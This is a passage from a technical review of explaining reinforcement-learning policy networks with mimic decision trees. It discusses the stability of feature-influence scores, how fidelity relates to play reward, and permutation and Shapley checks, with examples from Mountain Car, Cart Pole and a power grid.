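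The ranking can also depend on how the trees choose their splits, even when the data are perfect. Louppe illustrates this with a digital display that shows the digits 0 to 9 using seven segments. The task is to identify the digit, with each segment as a binary feature. There is no noise, and ten examples cover every case. When the trees choose splits at random, the middle segment scores slightly higher than the upper right one, 0.54 against 0.53. When they always take the best split, the middle segment scores lower, 0.41 against 0.48. These trees always have one of the two left segments at the root, so they never measure how informative the other segments are on their own.

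An easy way to check whether a feature's score is due to chance is to add random columns to the tree's training data. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to census data and found that the standard score ranked it third out of 14 features, while the corrected scores put it close to zero. The check is even cleaner for a policy, because the network never receives the random columns and so any score they get must be due to chance. The random columns should include a binary one, a continuous one and one that stays constant within each episode, so that each real feature can be compared with a similar random one. For held-out scoring, the researcher should likewise hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring states in one episode are nearly identical.

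### Fitting the tree again

Random columns help identify features that score well by luck, but two features that both matter can still swap ranks from one fit to the next. Refitting the tree on newly collected data shows whether they do.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, did this with random forests as teachers. They made new examples by slightly perturbing the real ones, labelled them with the forest's predictions and fitted a tree with up to six levels. They repeated this 100 times for the same forest on each of eight data sets. For five of these data sets, the second column of the table shows how many different trees they got when the sample for each tree was fixed at nine times the size of the original training set.

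| Data set | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, with stability test | Most common tree, with test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 times |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 times |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 times |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 times |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 times |

When Zhou and colleagues used a fixed sample, nearly every refit produced a different tree in most of the data sets. The trees agreed with the forest on about 80% of predictions with or without stabilisation, so measuring fidelity would not have revealed the instability.

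The last two columns come from a test that decides how much data each split needs. At every node, the algorithm compares the best split with each rival and estimates the probability that a new sample would reverse their order. If these probabilities add up to more than a limit α, it generates more examples and tries again. For a single rival, let Δ be the observed difference between the two splits' Gini indices, and let τ²/*n* be the variance of that difference in a sample of size *n*. The sample is large enough when

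$$n > \frac{2\tau^2 z_\alpha^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.28 for α = 0.1. The factor of 2 is there because the current sample and the new one both vary. If τ is 0.3, a difference of 0.01 needs about 3,000 examples, and a difference of 0.001 needs about 300,000. For an exact copy of a feature the difference is zero, so no sample is ever large enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped at 500,000 examples per split and took the best split so far.

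Even with the test, a whole tree is hard to reproduce. A tree with six levels has up to 31 splits. If each had a 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur only 20% of the time.

These counts probably exaggerate how much influence scores would vary. Zhou and colleagues counted two trees as different if they differed in any feature or threshold, even though a small shift in one threshold near the bottom of a tree barely affects a score. They didn't report scores for the refitted trees. The test should work for a policy network, since it needs only the teacher's outputs, but it assumes the examples are independent, and consecutive states are not.

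### Trees with leaf models

A tree with linear leaf models has another source of instability, because different combinations of splits and leaf models can represent similar functions. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared four algorithms that grow such trees.

| Algorithm | How it chooses the feature to split on |
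|---|---|
| SLIM | tries every cut, fits a linear formula on each side and keeps the cut with the smallest error |
| MOB | tests whether the formula's coefficients change as each feature changes |
| CTree | tests for the same kind of change with a measure that is better at detecting smooth trends |
| GUIDE | tests whether the formula's errors tend to be positive or negative for different values of a feature |

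The last three choose the feature first and then the threshold, which avoids the bias towards features with many values. SLIM and LMUT search over every feature and threshold at once, so they could have that bias.

Herbinger and colleagues simulated data from known formulas, trained a teacher on 1,000 examples and fitted all four kinds of tree to its predictions. They did this 100 times for each setting. In the first setting, two continuous features interact smoothly:

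$$y = x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$$

With an XGBoost model as the teacher and similar stopping rules, all four algorithms explained about 99% of the variance in the teacher's predictions on new data. But the number of leaves ranged from 8 to 17 for SLIM and GUIDE, from 11 to 17 for CTree and from 11 to 15 for MOB. Changing the stopping rule affected the number of leaves even more. When each SLIM split had to improve the fit by 15% instead of 5%, the average tree shrank from 14 leaves to 2, while the variance explained fell only from 99% to 96%. An influence score would have lost most of its terms along with the splits.

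The second setting shows how much the choice of algorithm could change a ranking. The target depends mainly on $x_2$, whose slope is −8, 0, 8 or 16 depending on a binary feature $x_3$ and on whether $x_1$ is above its mean. SLIM and GUIDE split on $x_1$ and $x_3$, and with the 5% stopping rule and the XGBoost teacher they always produced four leaves. MOB and CTree mostly split on $x_2$ instead, and they fitted worse despite using many more leaves.

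Herbinger and colleagues didn't compute influence scores, but some can be inferred from the splits. In a four-leaf tree that splits only on $x_1$ and $x_3$, $x_2$ scores zero, although it accounts for nearly all of the output. In a tree that mostly splits on $x_2$, it would probably score highest. Both kinds of tree approximate the same function, but the SLIM and GUIDE trees are more accurate and easier to read. A researcher would sensibly prefer them, and the split-based score would then miss the most important feature.

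Herbinger and colleagues measured stability with the Rand index, the proportion of pairs of examples that are either in the same leaf in both trees or in different leaves in both. They compared only trees with the same number of leaves. MOB and CTree were generally more stable in a third setting that combined smooth and abrupt interactions, and in the first setting when the trees were small. Because the Rand index compares only how trees group examples, it can miss a change in the feature used to split them. If one Mountain Car tree splits on velocity and another on its copy, they divide the visited states identically and get a perfect Rand index, but the influence scores of the two features are reversed.

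### All the trees that fit

A more serious limit of refitting is that every refit can have the same error. In the earlier example with *a*, *b* and their sum *c*, a hundred refits would all give *c* 100% of the score, although the teacher doesn't use *c*.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, whose shuffling measure came up at the start, have a method that would catch this. It considers every model in some class that fits nearly as well as the best one, whether or not a particular algorithm would find it. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature in that set:

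$$\left[\ \min_{f \in R_\varepsilon} \text{MR}_j(f),\ \max_{f \in R_\varepsilon} \text{MR}_j(f)\ \right]$$

Here $\text{MR}_j(f)$ is the reliance of model *f* on feature *j*, and $R_\varepsilon$ contains the models whose error is within ε of a reference model's. For mimic trees, the error would be the tree's disagreement with the network. Reliance is better measured as the increase in error after shuffling the feature than as a ratio, because the ratio would divide by zero for a tree that imitates the network perfectly.

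Suppose a teacher's output equals the velocity, which is 1 or −1 equally often, and the state also includes an exact copy of the velocity. A tree that splits on the original fits perfectly, and shuffling the original raises its mean squared error from 0 to 2. A tree that splits on the copy also fits perfectly, but shuffling the original doesn't change its error. The range for the original therefore runs from 0 to at least 2, as does the range for the copy. These ranges correctly indicate that it's impossible to tell from the visited states which velocity the teacher uses. In the example with *c*, a tree that splits on *a* and then *b* also fits perfectly, so the range for *c* includes zero.

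If the class contains a model that computes exactly the same function as the network, that model has no imitation error and belongs to the set, so the network's own reliance must lie within the range. If the range also excludes zero, the network relies on the feature. But a small tree can almost never compute the same function as a network, so this guarantee doesn't hold for the trees people want to read. A class large enough to contain the network may also produce ranges too wide to be useful. Finding the ends of the range requires searching the whole class, and Fisher and colleagues worked out how to do this for linear and kernel models, but not for large trees.

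A range also depends on the data collected. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly, Katta, Rudin and Browne account for this by drawing many resamples of the data, finding the Rashomon set for each and computing the feature's importance in every model. For any value *k*, their method gives the proportion of models in which the importance is at most *k*, averaged over the resamples. This distribution shows whether a high score is typical or comes from a few unusual models. They list the sets exactly for sparse decision trees, which is practical only when the trees are small. A tree with hundreds of leaves, like the first docking tree, is far too large.

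### A refit check for an agent

For a large mimic tree, repeated fitting is the practical option. The researcher keeps the network fixed, runs it on several sets of episodes with new random starting states, and fits a tree to each set with the same settings. They then convert each tree's influence scores to shares of the total and report the range of each feature's share and how often each pair of features switches order.

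New episodes are better than resamples of the old ones. Strobl and colleagues found that drawing examples with replacement creates false associations, because some examples appear two or three times, and that the effect is stronger for features with many categories. Medical researchers often have to resample, but an agent in a simulator can play new episodes.

The interval method from Zhu and colleagues is faster because it needs only one tree, but it isn't a good substitute here. They compared their interval widths with the spread of Shapley values over 100 refits on resampled data. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. Their method keeps the splits fixed, while refitting a single tree can change the splits completely.

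The number of refits limits what their agreement can show. If two features keep the same order in 20 refits, the probability of a swap could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no swaps. With 100 refits, the limit falls to 3%. Small trees are fairly quick to refit. The 50-leaf docking tree took about two minutes, so 20 refits would take about 40 minutes plus the time to collect the data.

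If the order changes, a second round with more episodes helps explain why. Sampling error should shrink as the data grow, while two features that are exact substitutes will keep swapping places. Changing the depth limit or the error threshold tests whether the ranking depends on the settings. Retraining the network from a new random seed tests whether the ranking is typical of agents trained this way. The researcher should report the variation across seeds separately, because a different network may really use different features.

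No published study of a policy network appears to have reported influence scores over repeated fits like this. Green and Sheppard averaged the number of leaves over several trees, and the RAMi paper checked whether two encoders learned the same variables, but neither study reported how much influence scores varied. In Liu and colleagues' Cart Pole results, cart velocity scores 13% higher than cart position, but only one set of scores was published, so readers cannot tell whether a second tree would rank the two features in the same order.

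## How closely the tree matches the network in prediction and in play

An influence score describes only the trees, even if it comes out the same in a hundred refits. Researchers usually connect it to the network by arguing that the tree is a good copy. Green and Sheppard explicitly assume that the closer a mimic tree's performance is to the network's, the better an interpretation of the tree applies to the network. Farooq and Iqbal's audit trail for their drones depends on the same assumption.

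Researchers measure both fidelity and play performance. Fidelity can be the average error in the Q values or the percentage of states where the tree and the network choose the same action. Play performance is the average reward when the tree controls the agent. Liu and colleagues used both measures and consider play performance more relevant to reinforcement learning. They point out that a tree with perfect fidelity would play identically to the network, but one with approximate fidelity may play quite differently.

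### Accurate trees that play badly

The 2018 experiments compared LMUT with five other tree algorithms. CART and one version of M5 store a constant in each leaf, while the other version of M5 stores a linear formula. FIMT and its variant FIMT-AF also use linear formulas, but update the tree after every example. All six learned from the record of the DQN's training. The errors in the table are average absolute errors in Q value on held-out parts of that record, and the rewards come from 100 games.

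| Method | Mountain Car error | Mountain Car reward | Cart Pole error | Cart Pole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5, linear leaves | 0.183 | −178.72 | 19.06 | 49.99 |
| M5, constant leaves | 0.265 | −200.00 | 25.74 | 65.59 |
| CART | 0.284 | −157.19 | 15.97 | 100.52 |
| LMUT | 0.467 | −154.57 | 13.83 | 145.80 |
| FIMT-AF | 2.760 | −197.22 | 31.78 | 37.25 |
| FIMT | 3.766 | −190.41 | 43.45 | 42.88 |
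| DQN (teacher) | – | −126.43 | – | 175.52 |

In Mountain Car, M5 with linear leaves had the lowest error, well under half of LMUT's, but its reward was 24 points worse than LMUT's. M5 with constant leaves had the second-lowest error and never reached the flag. FIMT did slightly better than that, although its error was 14 times as large. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and reward is 0.03, so the more accurate trees did not tend to play better. In Cart Pole they did, with a correlation of 0.89, and LMUT was best on both measures.

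LMUT came closest to the teacher when it learned by active play, with rewards of −149.91 in Mountain Car and 147.91 in Cart Pole. The Cart Pole reward is 84% of the teacher's.

Liu and colleagues explain the results by how each method balances coverage, which means matching the network across a large part of the state space, and optimality, which means matching it in the states that matter most for performance. CART and M5 fit the whole training record equally, including the poor early play, so they get good coverage but often choose poorly in key states. LMUT fits recent transitions more closely, and those come from a network that already plays well. FIMT adapts only to the latest examples and never builds adequate formulas in its leaves.

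This is plausible, but a tree doesn't learn to act clumsily just because the record contains clumsy actions, since its targets are the finished network's Q values, which should be low for a bad action. The harm would come from using splits on states that a good player never reaches. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by reporting each tree's error separately for the states that the finished network visits, but they didn't.

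A tree with low average error can also play badly because it chooses the wrong action only when its errors outweigh the gap between two Q values. If the network's values for two actions are −30.0 and −30.3, errors of 0.2 in opposite directions can reverse their order. If the values are −30 and −35, errors of 2 in opposite directions don't change the order, even though they add ten times as much to the average error.

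### Two teachers of equal skill

Green and Sheppard suspected that how well a tree plays depends on the teacher network as well as the tree. To test this, they needed pairs of networks that played equally well but differed in how much noise they could withstand. They trained a DQN until it reached a target reward, such as 500 in Cart Pole, and saved it. They then trained it for at least 1,000 more episodes, until it reached the target again, and saved a second version. The more robust network was the one that kept playing well with more random noise added to its Q values. In Cart Pole, this was the version with less training.

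They fitted LMUTs to both networks with and without the two kinds of pruning described earlier. Prepruning is the error threshold for splits, and postpruning is the later removal of branches that predict fresh data badly. For every combination, they grew five trees on 30,000 transitions each, used another 30,000 for postpruning, and measured the error on 10,000 more. These are the Cart Pole results:

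| Pruning | Error, less robust teacher | Reward | Error, more robust teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 19.4 | 1.60 | 53.9 |
| Postpruning | 1.20 | 17.3 | 1.42 | 62.2 |
| Prepruning | 2.99 | 17.3 | 1.31 | 64.4 |
| Both | 1.13 | 15.2 | 1.34 | 74.9 |

Both teachers scored 500, and an agent pushing at random scored 21.4. A postpruned tree of one teacher scored below the random agent with a median error of 1.20, while an unpruned tree of the other teacher scored 53.9 despite a higher error of 1.60. For the less robust teacher, postpruning cut the error by almost two thirds, but the reward fell slightly. A tree can score below the random agent because it repeats the same wrong push whenever the same situation recurs, while random pushes partly cancel out.

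The reported errors probably also understate the errors of single trees. Green and Sheppard averaged the five trees' predictions before comparing them with the network, which cancels some of the individual mistakes, but each tree played on its own. And a median doesn't show how large the worst errors are.

The networks' noise thresholds help explain the poor play. In Cart Pole, the thresholds were 0.019 and 0.066 in squared units, which correspond to uniform noise of about ±0.24 and ±0.44 in the Q values. The median error of 1.20 is five times the noise that the less robust network could tolerate. Some of that error may be the same for both actions and therefore harmless, but the networks can tolerate little of the rest.

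The same calculation doesn't work for Mountain Car. Trees of the less robust teacher had errors of 131 to 158 and never reached the flag. Trees of the more robust one had errors about three times as large, 462 to 497, but scored around −154, close to their teacher's −141. Errors of this size are strange because, with a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, no correct Q value can be below −100. The networks also kept driving well with noise of roughly ±76 and ±108, which suggests that their Q values were on a much larger scale than the real returns. A network can drive well with such values as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but an error of 462 is hard to interpret without dividing it by the spread of that network's own Q values. Because this scale can differ between networks, comparing errors between the two Cart Pole teachers is also less certain than comparing trees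 of the same teacher.

The third task was to swing a two-jointed chain up to a target height. For the less robust teacher, pruning hardly changed the error, which stayed between 25.3 and 25.9. The reward ranged from −306 to −397.

Green and Sheppard conclude that robust teachers usually produce trees that play better. But they compared only one pair of networks per task, so other differences between the networks could also have affected the results. Even so, the results are a reason not to trust LMUTs in general just because one of them imitated its teacher well. The Cart Pole tree in Liu and colleagues' experiment earned 84% of its teacher's reward, while the best one in Green and Sheppard's earned 15%.

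### Weights from formulas that did not fit

Green and Sheppard had to replace inherited leaf weights with random ones because the inherited weights gave bad results, which they attributed to the parent having learned partly from states that belonged in a different leaf. This also matters for the influence scores, because the weight bracket in the LMUT formula uses similar weights. If those weights predict Q values badly in some region, the split feature's share of them is a poor measure of how the network responds to the feature there.

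Random starting weights improved the trees, but if the updates stop early, the share partly reflects the random start. Both choices also leave another problem, because the score takes its weights only from the formulas of leaves that were split, and a leaf splits because its formula still fits poorly.

The bracket does limited damage because it can only reorder features whose scores are fairly close. Leaving it out, as in the ice hockey study, avoids the problem and loses little.

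### Why small errors grow

When a tree only predicts, a mistake in one state has no effect on the next. When it acts, its mistakes change which states it meets. Suppose an episode lasts *T* steps with a reward of 1 for each, and the tree has a probability ε of choosing wrongly at each step as long as it stays among the teacher's usual states. After its first mistake, it may be somewhere its training data never covered, and in the worst case it earns nothing from then on. A first mistake at step *t* then costs at most $T - t + 1$, so the expected loss is at most

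$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

In a 200-step episode with one mistake per 1,000 decisions, the tree loses at most about 20 points of reward on average. If it could always recover from a mistake after losing 5 points, it would lose only about 1 point on average. The first figure grows with the square of the episode's length, and the second in proportion to the length.

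A high agreement rate can therefore still allow a lot of drift. Farooq and Iqbal collected 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes, about 100 per episode. At the 97.9% agreement they measured, if disagreements were independent, a drone would complete only 12% of episodes without one. This is one reason their separate runs of the original networks matter for their safety claims.

DAgger, the algorithm that VIPER builds on, gives the tree examples of how to recover from its mistakes, because each round adds the teacher's actions in the states that the latest tree reached. If the first tree lets the Mountain Car roll back too soon, the next data set includes that state and the action the teacher would take there. These examples are easy to collect when the teacher is a network, because it can compute an action for any state. The random moves in active play also provide some examples of recovery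 by pushing the agent off its usual path, but they don't target the tree's mistakes.

DAgger assumes that the teacher knows how to recover. Green and Sheppard suspect that their network sometimes didn't, because the trees led the agent into parts of the state space where the network had never learned a robust policy. They suggest training the network further on the states that the tree visits and then fitting a new tree. This might well produce a better match, but the new tree would explain the retrained network, not the original.

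### Agreement on actions

Studies that compare actions instead of Q values also find that high agreement and high reward do not always occur together. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extended an earlier method, SILVER, to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with 9 actions and Road Runner with 18. They used an encoder to reduce each screen to 16 numbers, computed Shapley values for these, and grouped the states into one cluster per action. For every pair of clusters, they looked for a state about halfway between the two and recorded the network's action in that state. This gave only 36 training examples for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner.

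In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression (a classifier that turns weighted sums of the features into action probabilities) matched 82.9% of one network's actions but played poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree matched only 54.7% of another network's actions but scored slightly higher than the network. This is probably because several of the 18 controls have much the same effect at a given moment, so choosing a different one counts as a disagreement but does not lower the score.

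A newer version of the method drops the halfway states and trains on every state from 1,000 episodes. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report the clearest case of a model with higher agreement earning a lower return, for a DQN in Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the network's return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%.

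They conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a controller to deploy, but not for explaining the network, because a model that gets twice the network's return is evidently doing something different. The logistic regression may fly better, but its weights probably wouldn't explain why the network flies badly.

High agreement can also be trivial. One of the networks in *ReShap* took the same action throughout its Ms. Pac-Man episodes, so every model matched it perfectly, and the researchers rightly discount the result. A tree could copy this network without any splits, so all its influence scores would be zero. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree, which outperformed its power-grid teacher, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. Much of the tree's 78.3% agreement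 may come from that leaf. Researchers should compare a tree's agreement with that of a rule that always picks the teacher's most common action.

Reward has the opposite weakness, since policies that behave differently can earn the same reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, the teacher balances the pole with smoothly varying forces. The tree can produce only a few force levels and switches rapidly between them. It keeps the pole up, but its forces over time look nothing like the teacher's.

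A measure between the two would count how much each disagreement costs by the teacher's own estimate:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\bigl[Q(s, a_{\text{teacher}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{tree}})\bigr]$$

An equally good action adds nothing to this average, while a disastrous one adds a lot, even if it is rare. Deproost and colleagues argue for taking such losses into account when fitting the copy. In their hardest task, a two-legged walker, the version that used the teacher's value network reached a reward of 226 with 117 linear policies. A version that placed its policies at random reached 195 with 364 policies, and the teacher reached 313. In the three easier tasks, the two versions reached similar rewards, but random placement used about two to three times as many policies. The measure depends on the accuracy of the teacher's Q values, and the Mountain Car errors above suggest that these can be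 far off.

### Pruning for reward

Ringer and Tokic use reward to decide how far to simplify a tree. They start with a tree of up to 1,024 leaves, run it, and count the visits to each node. They remove a batch of the least visited nodes and run the tree again. If the reward has fallen too far, they split the batch in half and try each half separately, which finds the rarely visited nodes that the agent needs. In most of their tasks, this worked better than limiting the tree's depth or cutting branches where the labels were already nearly pure.

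In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the full tree earned an average reward of 236.5. The reward fell to 163.5 at 126 leaves, then rose to 206.4 at 32 leaves. That rise could be partly luck, because rewards varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 91 to 150. The tree with 32 leaves has only 31 splits, compared with 1,023 in the full tree, so an influence score has about 97% fewer terms, yet the agent still lands fairly well.

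Ringer and Tokic don't report how often the pruned trees agree with their teachers. Each edit only has to preserve reward, so a tree can gradually move away from the network while still earning about the same reward. Its scores then describe a compact policy that works, which is useful to anyone who plans to deploy it. They are weaker evidence about the network than the unpruned tree's scores, although the pruned tree is much easier to read.

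One of their clean-up steps merges the two leaves below a split when both give the same action. This changes the feature scores but not the agent's actions. Suppose a node holds 80 states labelled "left" and 20 labelled "right". A split on velocity separates 50 states that are all "left" from 50 that are 30 "left" and 20 "right". Both leaves give "left", but the split reduces the Gini index from 0.32 to 0.24, and this reduction counts towards velocity's score until the leaves are merged. Anyone who scores a classification tree should merge such leaves first.

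### From a match to shared reliance

If a tree scores 17 where the network it imitates scores 500, its play gives no reason to think that the two use features in the same way. The tree's ranking of the features could still be right, for example if it splits on the features the network uses but at slightly wrong thresholds. Bad play also matters less if the influence scores are only meant to describe the states the network visits. The tree can match the network closely in those states and fail only after its own mistakes lead it to others. Measuring the tree's error separately on the states the network visits and on those the tree visits would show whether this is happening.

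A good match can support a claim about reliance under one condition. Take two states that differ only in velocity, and suppose the tree's Q value is within δ of the network's in both. If the tree's output changes by $\Delta_{\text{tree}}$ between the two states, the network's output must change by at least

$$|\Delta_{\text{network}}| \geq |\Delta_{\text{tree}}| - 2\delta$$

If the tree's value changes by 5 between two states that differ only in velocity, and its error on each is at most 0.5, the network's value changes by at least 4, so the network relies on velocity. Mountain Car provides such pairs, at least approximately, because the car passes through the same positions at different speeds and in both directions. For a task with two features, low error on visited states can therefore be good evidence that the network relies on those features.

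The argument depends on pairs of states that differ in only one feature. These pairs become rarer as the number of features grows, and if two features always change together, no pair differs in just one of them. A tree can then match the network in every visited state and still split on a different feature from the one the network uses. Neither collecting more of the same states nor getting a better reward provides the missing pairs. A researcher has to construct them by changing one feature at a time and running the network on the results.

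## Comparing the tree's scores with tests on the network itself

A quick way to construct pairs of states that differ in one feature is to shuffle that feature's values among the states a policy has visited. If the network often picks a different action after the shuffle, it relies on the feature. This procedure, called permutation importance, works on any model with the same inputs, so a researcher can run it on both the network and the tree and compare the results.

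### Shuffling one feature at a time

For a policy, the steps are:

1. Collect states from the policy's runs and record the model's action in each.
2. Pick one feature and shuffle its values across the states, leaving the other features alone.
3. Run the model on the altered states and count how many actions have changed.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, average the counts, and move on to the next feature.

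Written as a formula, the score of feature *j* over *N* states is

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(s_i) \neq \pi(s_i^{(j)})\right]$$

where $\pi(s_i)$ is the action in state *i*, $s_i^{(j)}$ is the same state with a shuffled value of feature *j*, and the bracket counts 1 if the two actions differ and 0 otherwise.

In the four Mountain Car states from the first table, a network that always accelerates in the direction the car is already moving would push left in A and D and right in B and C. A shuffle that swaps A's velocity with B's and C's with D's would change all four actions. Over all possible shuffles, each state receives a velocity of the opposite sign half the time, so velocity scores 50%. Position scores zero because the network ignores it.

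This network ignores the copied velocity, so shuffling the copy changes none of its actions. The copy therefore scores zero, and the original velocity still scores 50%. For a tree that splits on the copy instead, the copy scores 50% and the original scores zero. Shuffling reveals this difference between the tree and the network, but measuring fidelity on the visited states cannot.

### The power-grid comparison

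Dmitruka and Freivalds made this comparison for their power-grid policy. The simulated grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, six generators and 11 loads. A line that stays overloaded may disconnect, and its power then flows through other lines and can overload them too. To prevent this, the agent can switch elements between the busbars (shared conductors) inside a substation, which changes the power's route. The agent has 219 possible actions. Its inputs include each line's loading relative to its limit and the topology, meaning which busbar each element is connected to.

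They trained the teacher with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. For the tree's training data, they kept only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state, they drew three actions from the teacher's probabilities and used them as labels. They fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest of 100 trees.

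The tree controlled the grid better than its teacher. In 100 new episodes of up to three simulated weeks, its mean reward was 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the teacher and 1,821 for an agent that does nothing. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the teacher.

The tree also imitates the teacher fairly well. It matched the teacher's most likely action in 78.3% of test states, or 99.9% if a match within the top three actions counts. Since one leaf covers most of the samples, the higher figure mostly means that the teacher ranks the same few actions highest.

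The feature scores look quite different for the two models:

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | impurity decrease | 14 of the top 20 features are topology variables, two are line loadings |
| Tree | permutation importance | bus assignment of element 8 ranks first; topology is the leading group |
| Random forest | permutation importance | bus assignment of element 8 ranks first; topology is the leading group |
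| Teacher | permutation importance | loading of line 11 ranks first; line loading is the leading group |

Impurity scores and permutation importance give largely similar results for the tree, so the impurity scores seem to describe it correctly. Permutation importance gives different results for the teacher network. Used to explain the network, the tree's scores would suggest that it relies mainly on which element is on which bus, but according to permutation importance it relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded.

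Dmitruka and Freivalds don't consider this difference a flaw in itself. Operators think about switching in terms of topology, so they may find the tree easier to audit than a controller whose decisions are explained only by line loadings. But Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree's rules may generalise poorly when the same topology occurs under different electrical conditions.

They attribute the difference to how easily trees can exploit discrete variables such as bus assignments. The way the states were selected may also have contributed. Every state in the tree's training data had a heavily loaded line, so the tree never had to learn to recognise when the grid was under stress. This would make loading less useful to the tree without changing how the teacher uses it.

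The result comes from one grid and one teacher, so it is uncertain how far it generalises. The teacher was also only partly trained. By the end of training, its value estimates explained about 15% of the variance in returns, and its choices were about as uncertain as a uniform random choice among four actions. A better-trained network might rely on other features or be easier to copy. The uncertainty in the teacher's choices also made the sampled labels noisy. The forest's agreement with the tree suggests that the ranking wasn't specific to one tree's splits, but both models learned from the same labels.

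The correlations between features are harder to deal with. Generation, demand and topology together determine how power flows through the lines. Moving an element to another bus changes the line loadings, so the tree and the teacher may detect much the same grid condition from different inputs. That would help explain why the tree works so well, but its scores could still be a poor guide to what the teacher would do if the sensor on line 11 failed.

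Correlations also make the permutation scores less reliable, as Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge. Shuffling only the loading of line 11, for example, produces states that nearly all violate the physics of the grid. Dmitruka and Freivalds also don't specify in the main text how they scored the shuffled predictions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the two models use their inputs differently, but weaker evidence about which features the teacher uses.

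### States that cannot occur

Shuffling can exaggerate a feature's role in normal behaviour. Suppose a network's output is $11v - 10v'$, where $v$ is the velocity, scaled to 1 or −1, and $v'$ is an exact copy of it. The output is then simply $v$ in every visited state. Shuffling the copy makes the two disagree in half the states and changes the output there by 20, ten times its normal range. The network does rely on the copy, and a fault in that sensor would cause serious errors, but the score overstates how much the copy influences the car's normal behaviour.

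Shuffling one feature at a time can also hide reliance. If a network takes the majority vote of three identical sensors, shuffling any one of them never changes the result, because the other two still agree. All three score zero even if nothing else affects the network's output, and adding their scores still gives zero. Shuffling the three together, so that each state receives a matching set of readings from another state, reveals the dependence. Researchers should therefore shuffle groups of related features as well as single ones.

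### Shapley values on plausible states

Another response is to stay within the states that the policy visits. Qian and colleagues describe how to do this with Shapley values, following the work of Beechey and colleagues, whose 2023 and 2025 papers first came up in connection with explaining behaviour and outcomes separately. Filling in the unknown features arbitrarily can produce states the network has never seen, so the method averages the policy over visited states that match the known features:

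$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} \Pr{}^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here *C* is the set of known features, $s_C$ contains their values in the current state, and $\Pr^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability of being in state $s'$ given those values when the agent follows the policy. These averages replace the tree's expected outputs in the Shapley formula.

These Shapley values use the conditional definition of an unknown feature, so a copy of the velocity gets half the credit even if the network ignores it. The averages used to calculate them depend only on the policy's outputs in visited states. If a mimic tree matches the network in all of those states, and both calculations use the same states, the two models get identical Shapley values whatever features they use. Comparing the values therefore can't reveal that the tree has substituted one feature for another. The values can describe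 which information is associated with a policy's actions, but a test of whether the network relies on a feature has to break the correlations between features at some point.

They also take a lot of computation, because each of the $2^n$ sets of known features needs its own average. Explaining one state takes four averages for Mountain Car, 512 for the docking vessel with its nine inputs, and 65,536 for the 16 features that Qian and colleagues extract from each game screen. The power-grid agent, with well over 100 inputs, would need more than $10^{30}$. Sampling makes this manageable but introduces some error. With 1,000 random orders of 16 features and 100 matching states for each average, explaining one state takes about 1.6 million outputs from the network. Tree SHAP avoids this work by using the tree's branches, which a network doesn't have.

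The averages are hard to estimate when features are continuous, because hardly any two visited states have exactly the same velocity. Estimating them requires fitting another model to predict which states are plausible, and that model's errors carry over into the scores.

Simpler versions of Shapley values treat the features as independent, which Gjærum and colleagues mention as an objection to SHAP, the usual software for computing them. This false assumption is useful for detecting substitutes, though, because it breaks the link between a feature and its copy. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* made a comparison of this general kind and describes the tree's attributions as apparently comparable to SHAP's. That is a loose standard, since two methods can agree on the leading feature while disagreeing about the rest. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning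 agent for automatic docking* (2021) applied SHAP, linear model trees and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single state, to the docking agent and assessed their suitability for the task.

A tree with linear leaves allows a more direct check. If a leaf's weight on velocity is 3, the tree predicts that raising velocity by 0.1 will raise the network's output by 0.3. A researcher can make that change, run the network on the new state and compare its output with the prediction. Because the change is small, the new state will often still be plausible. The docking studies, which run the tree and network side by side, would be a natural place to try this. Gjærum and colleagues compare the two models' outputs, paths and rewards but report no such test of the attributions.

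### Removing features

If a network hardly relies on a set of inputs, it should behave much the same without them. In the TU Wien thesis *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Stieger (2025) tested this on a PPO controller for heating and ventilation. The controller chooses a control strategy and sets the temperature, humidity and share of fresh air in a building with four zones. It has 37 inputs, including carbon dioxide levels, air flows, energy use and the time of day.

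Stieger kept the nine most important inputs and replaced the others with their averages over seven years, which cut the number of sensors by more than 70%. The reduced model was the PPO network itself, although one sentence in the thesis attributes the results to a regression tree. The network still needed a value for every input, and it could not be retrained without access to the simulated building.

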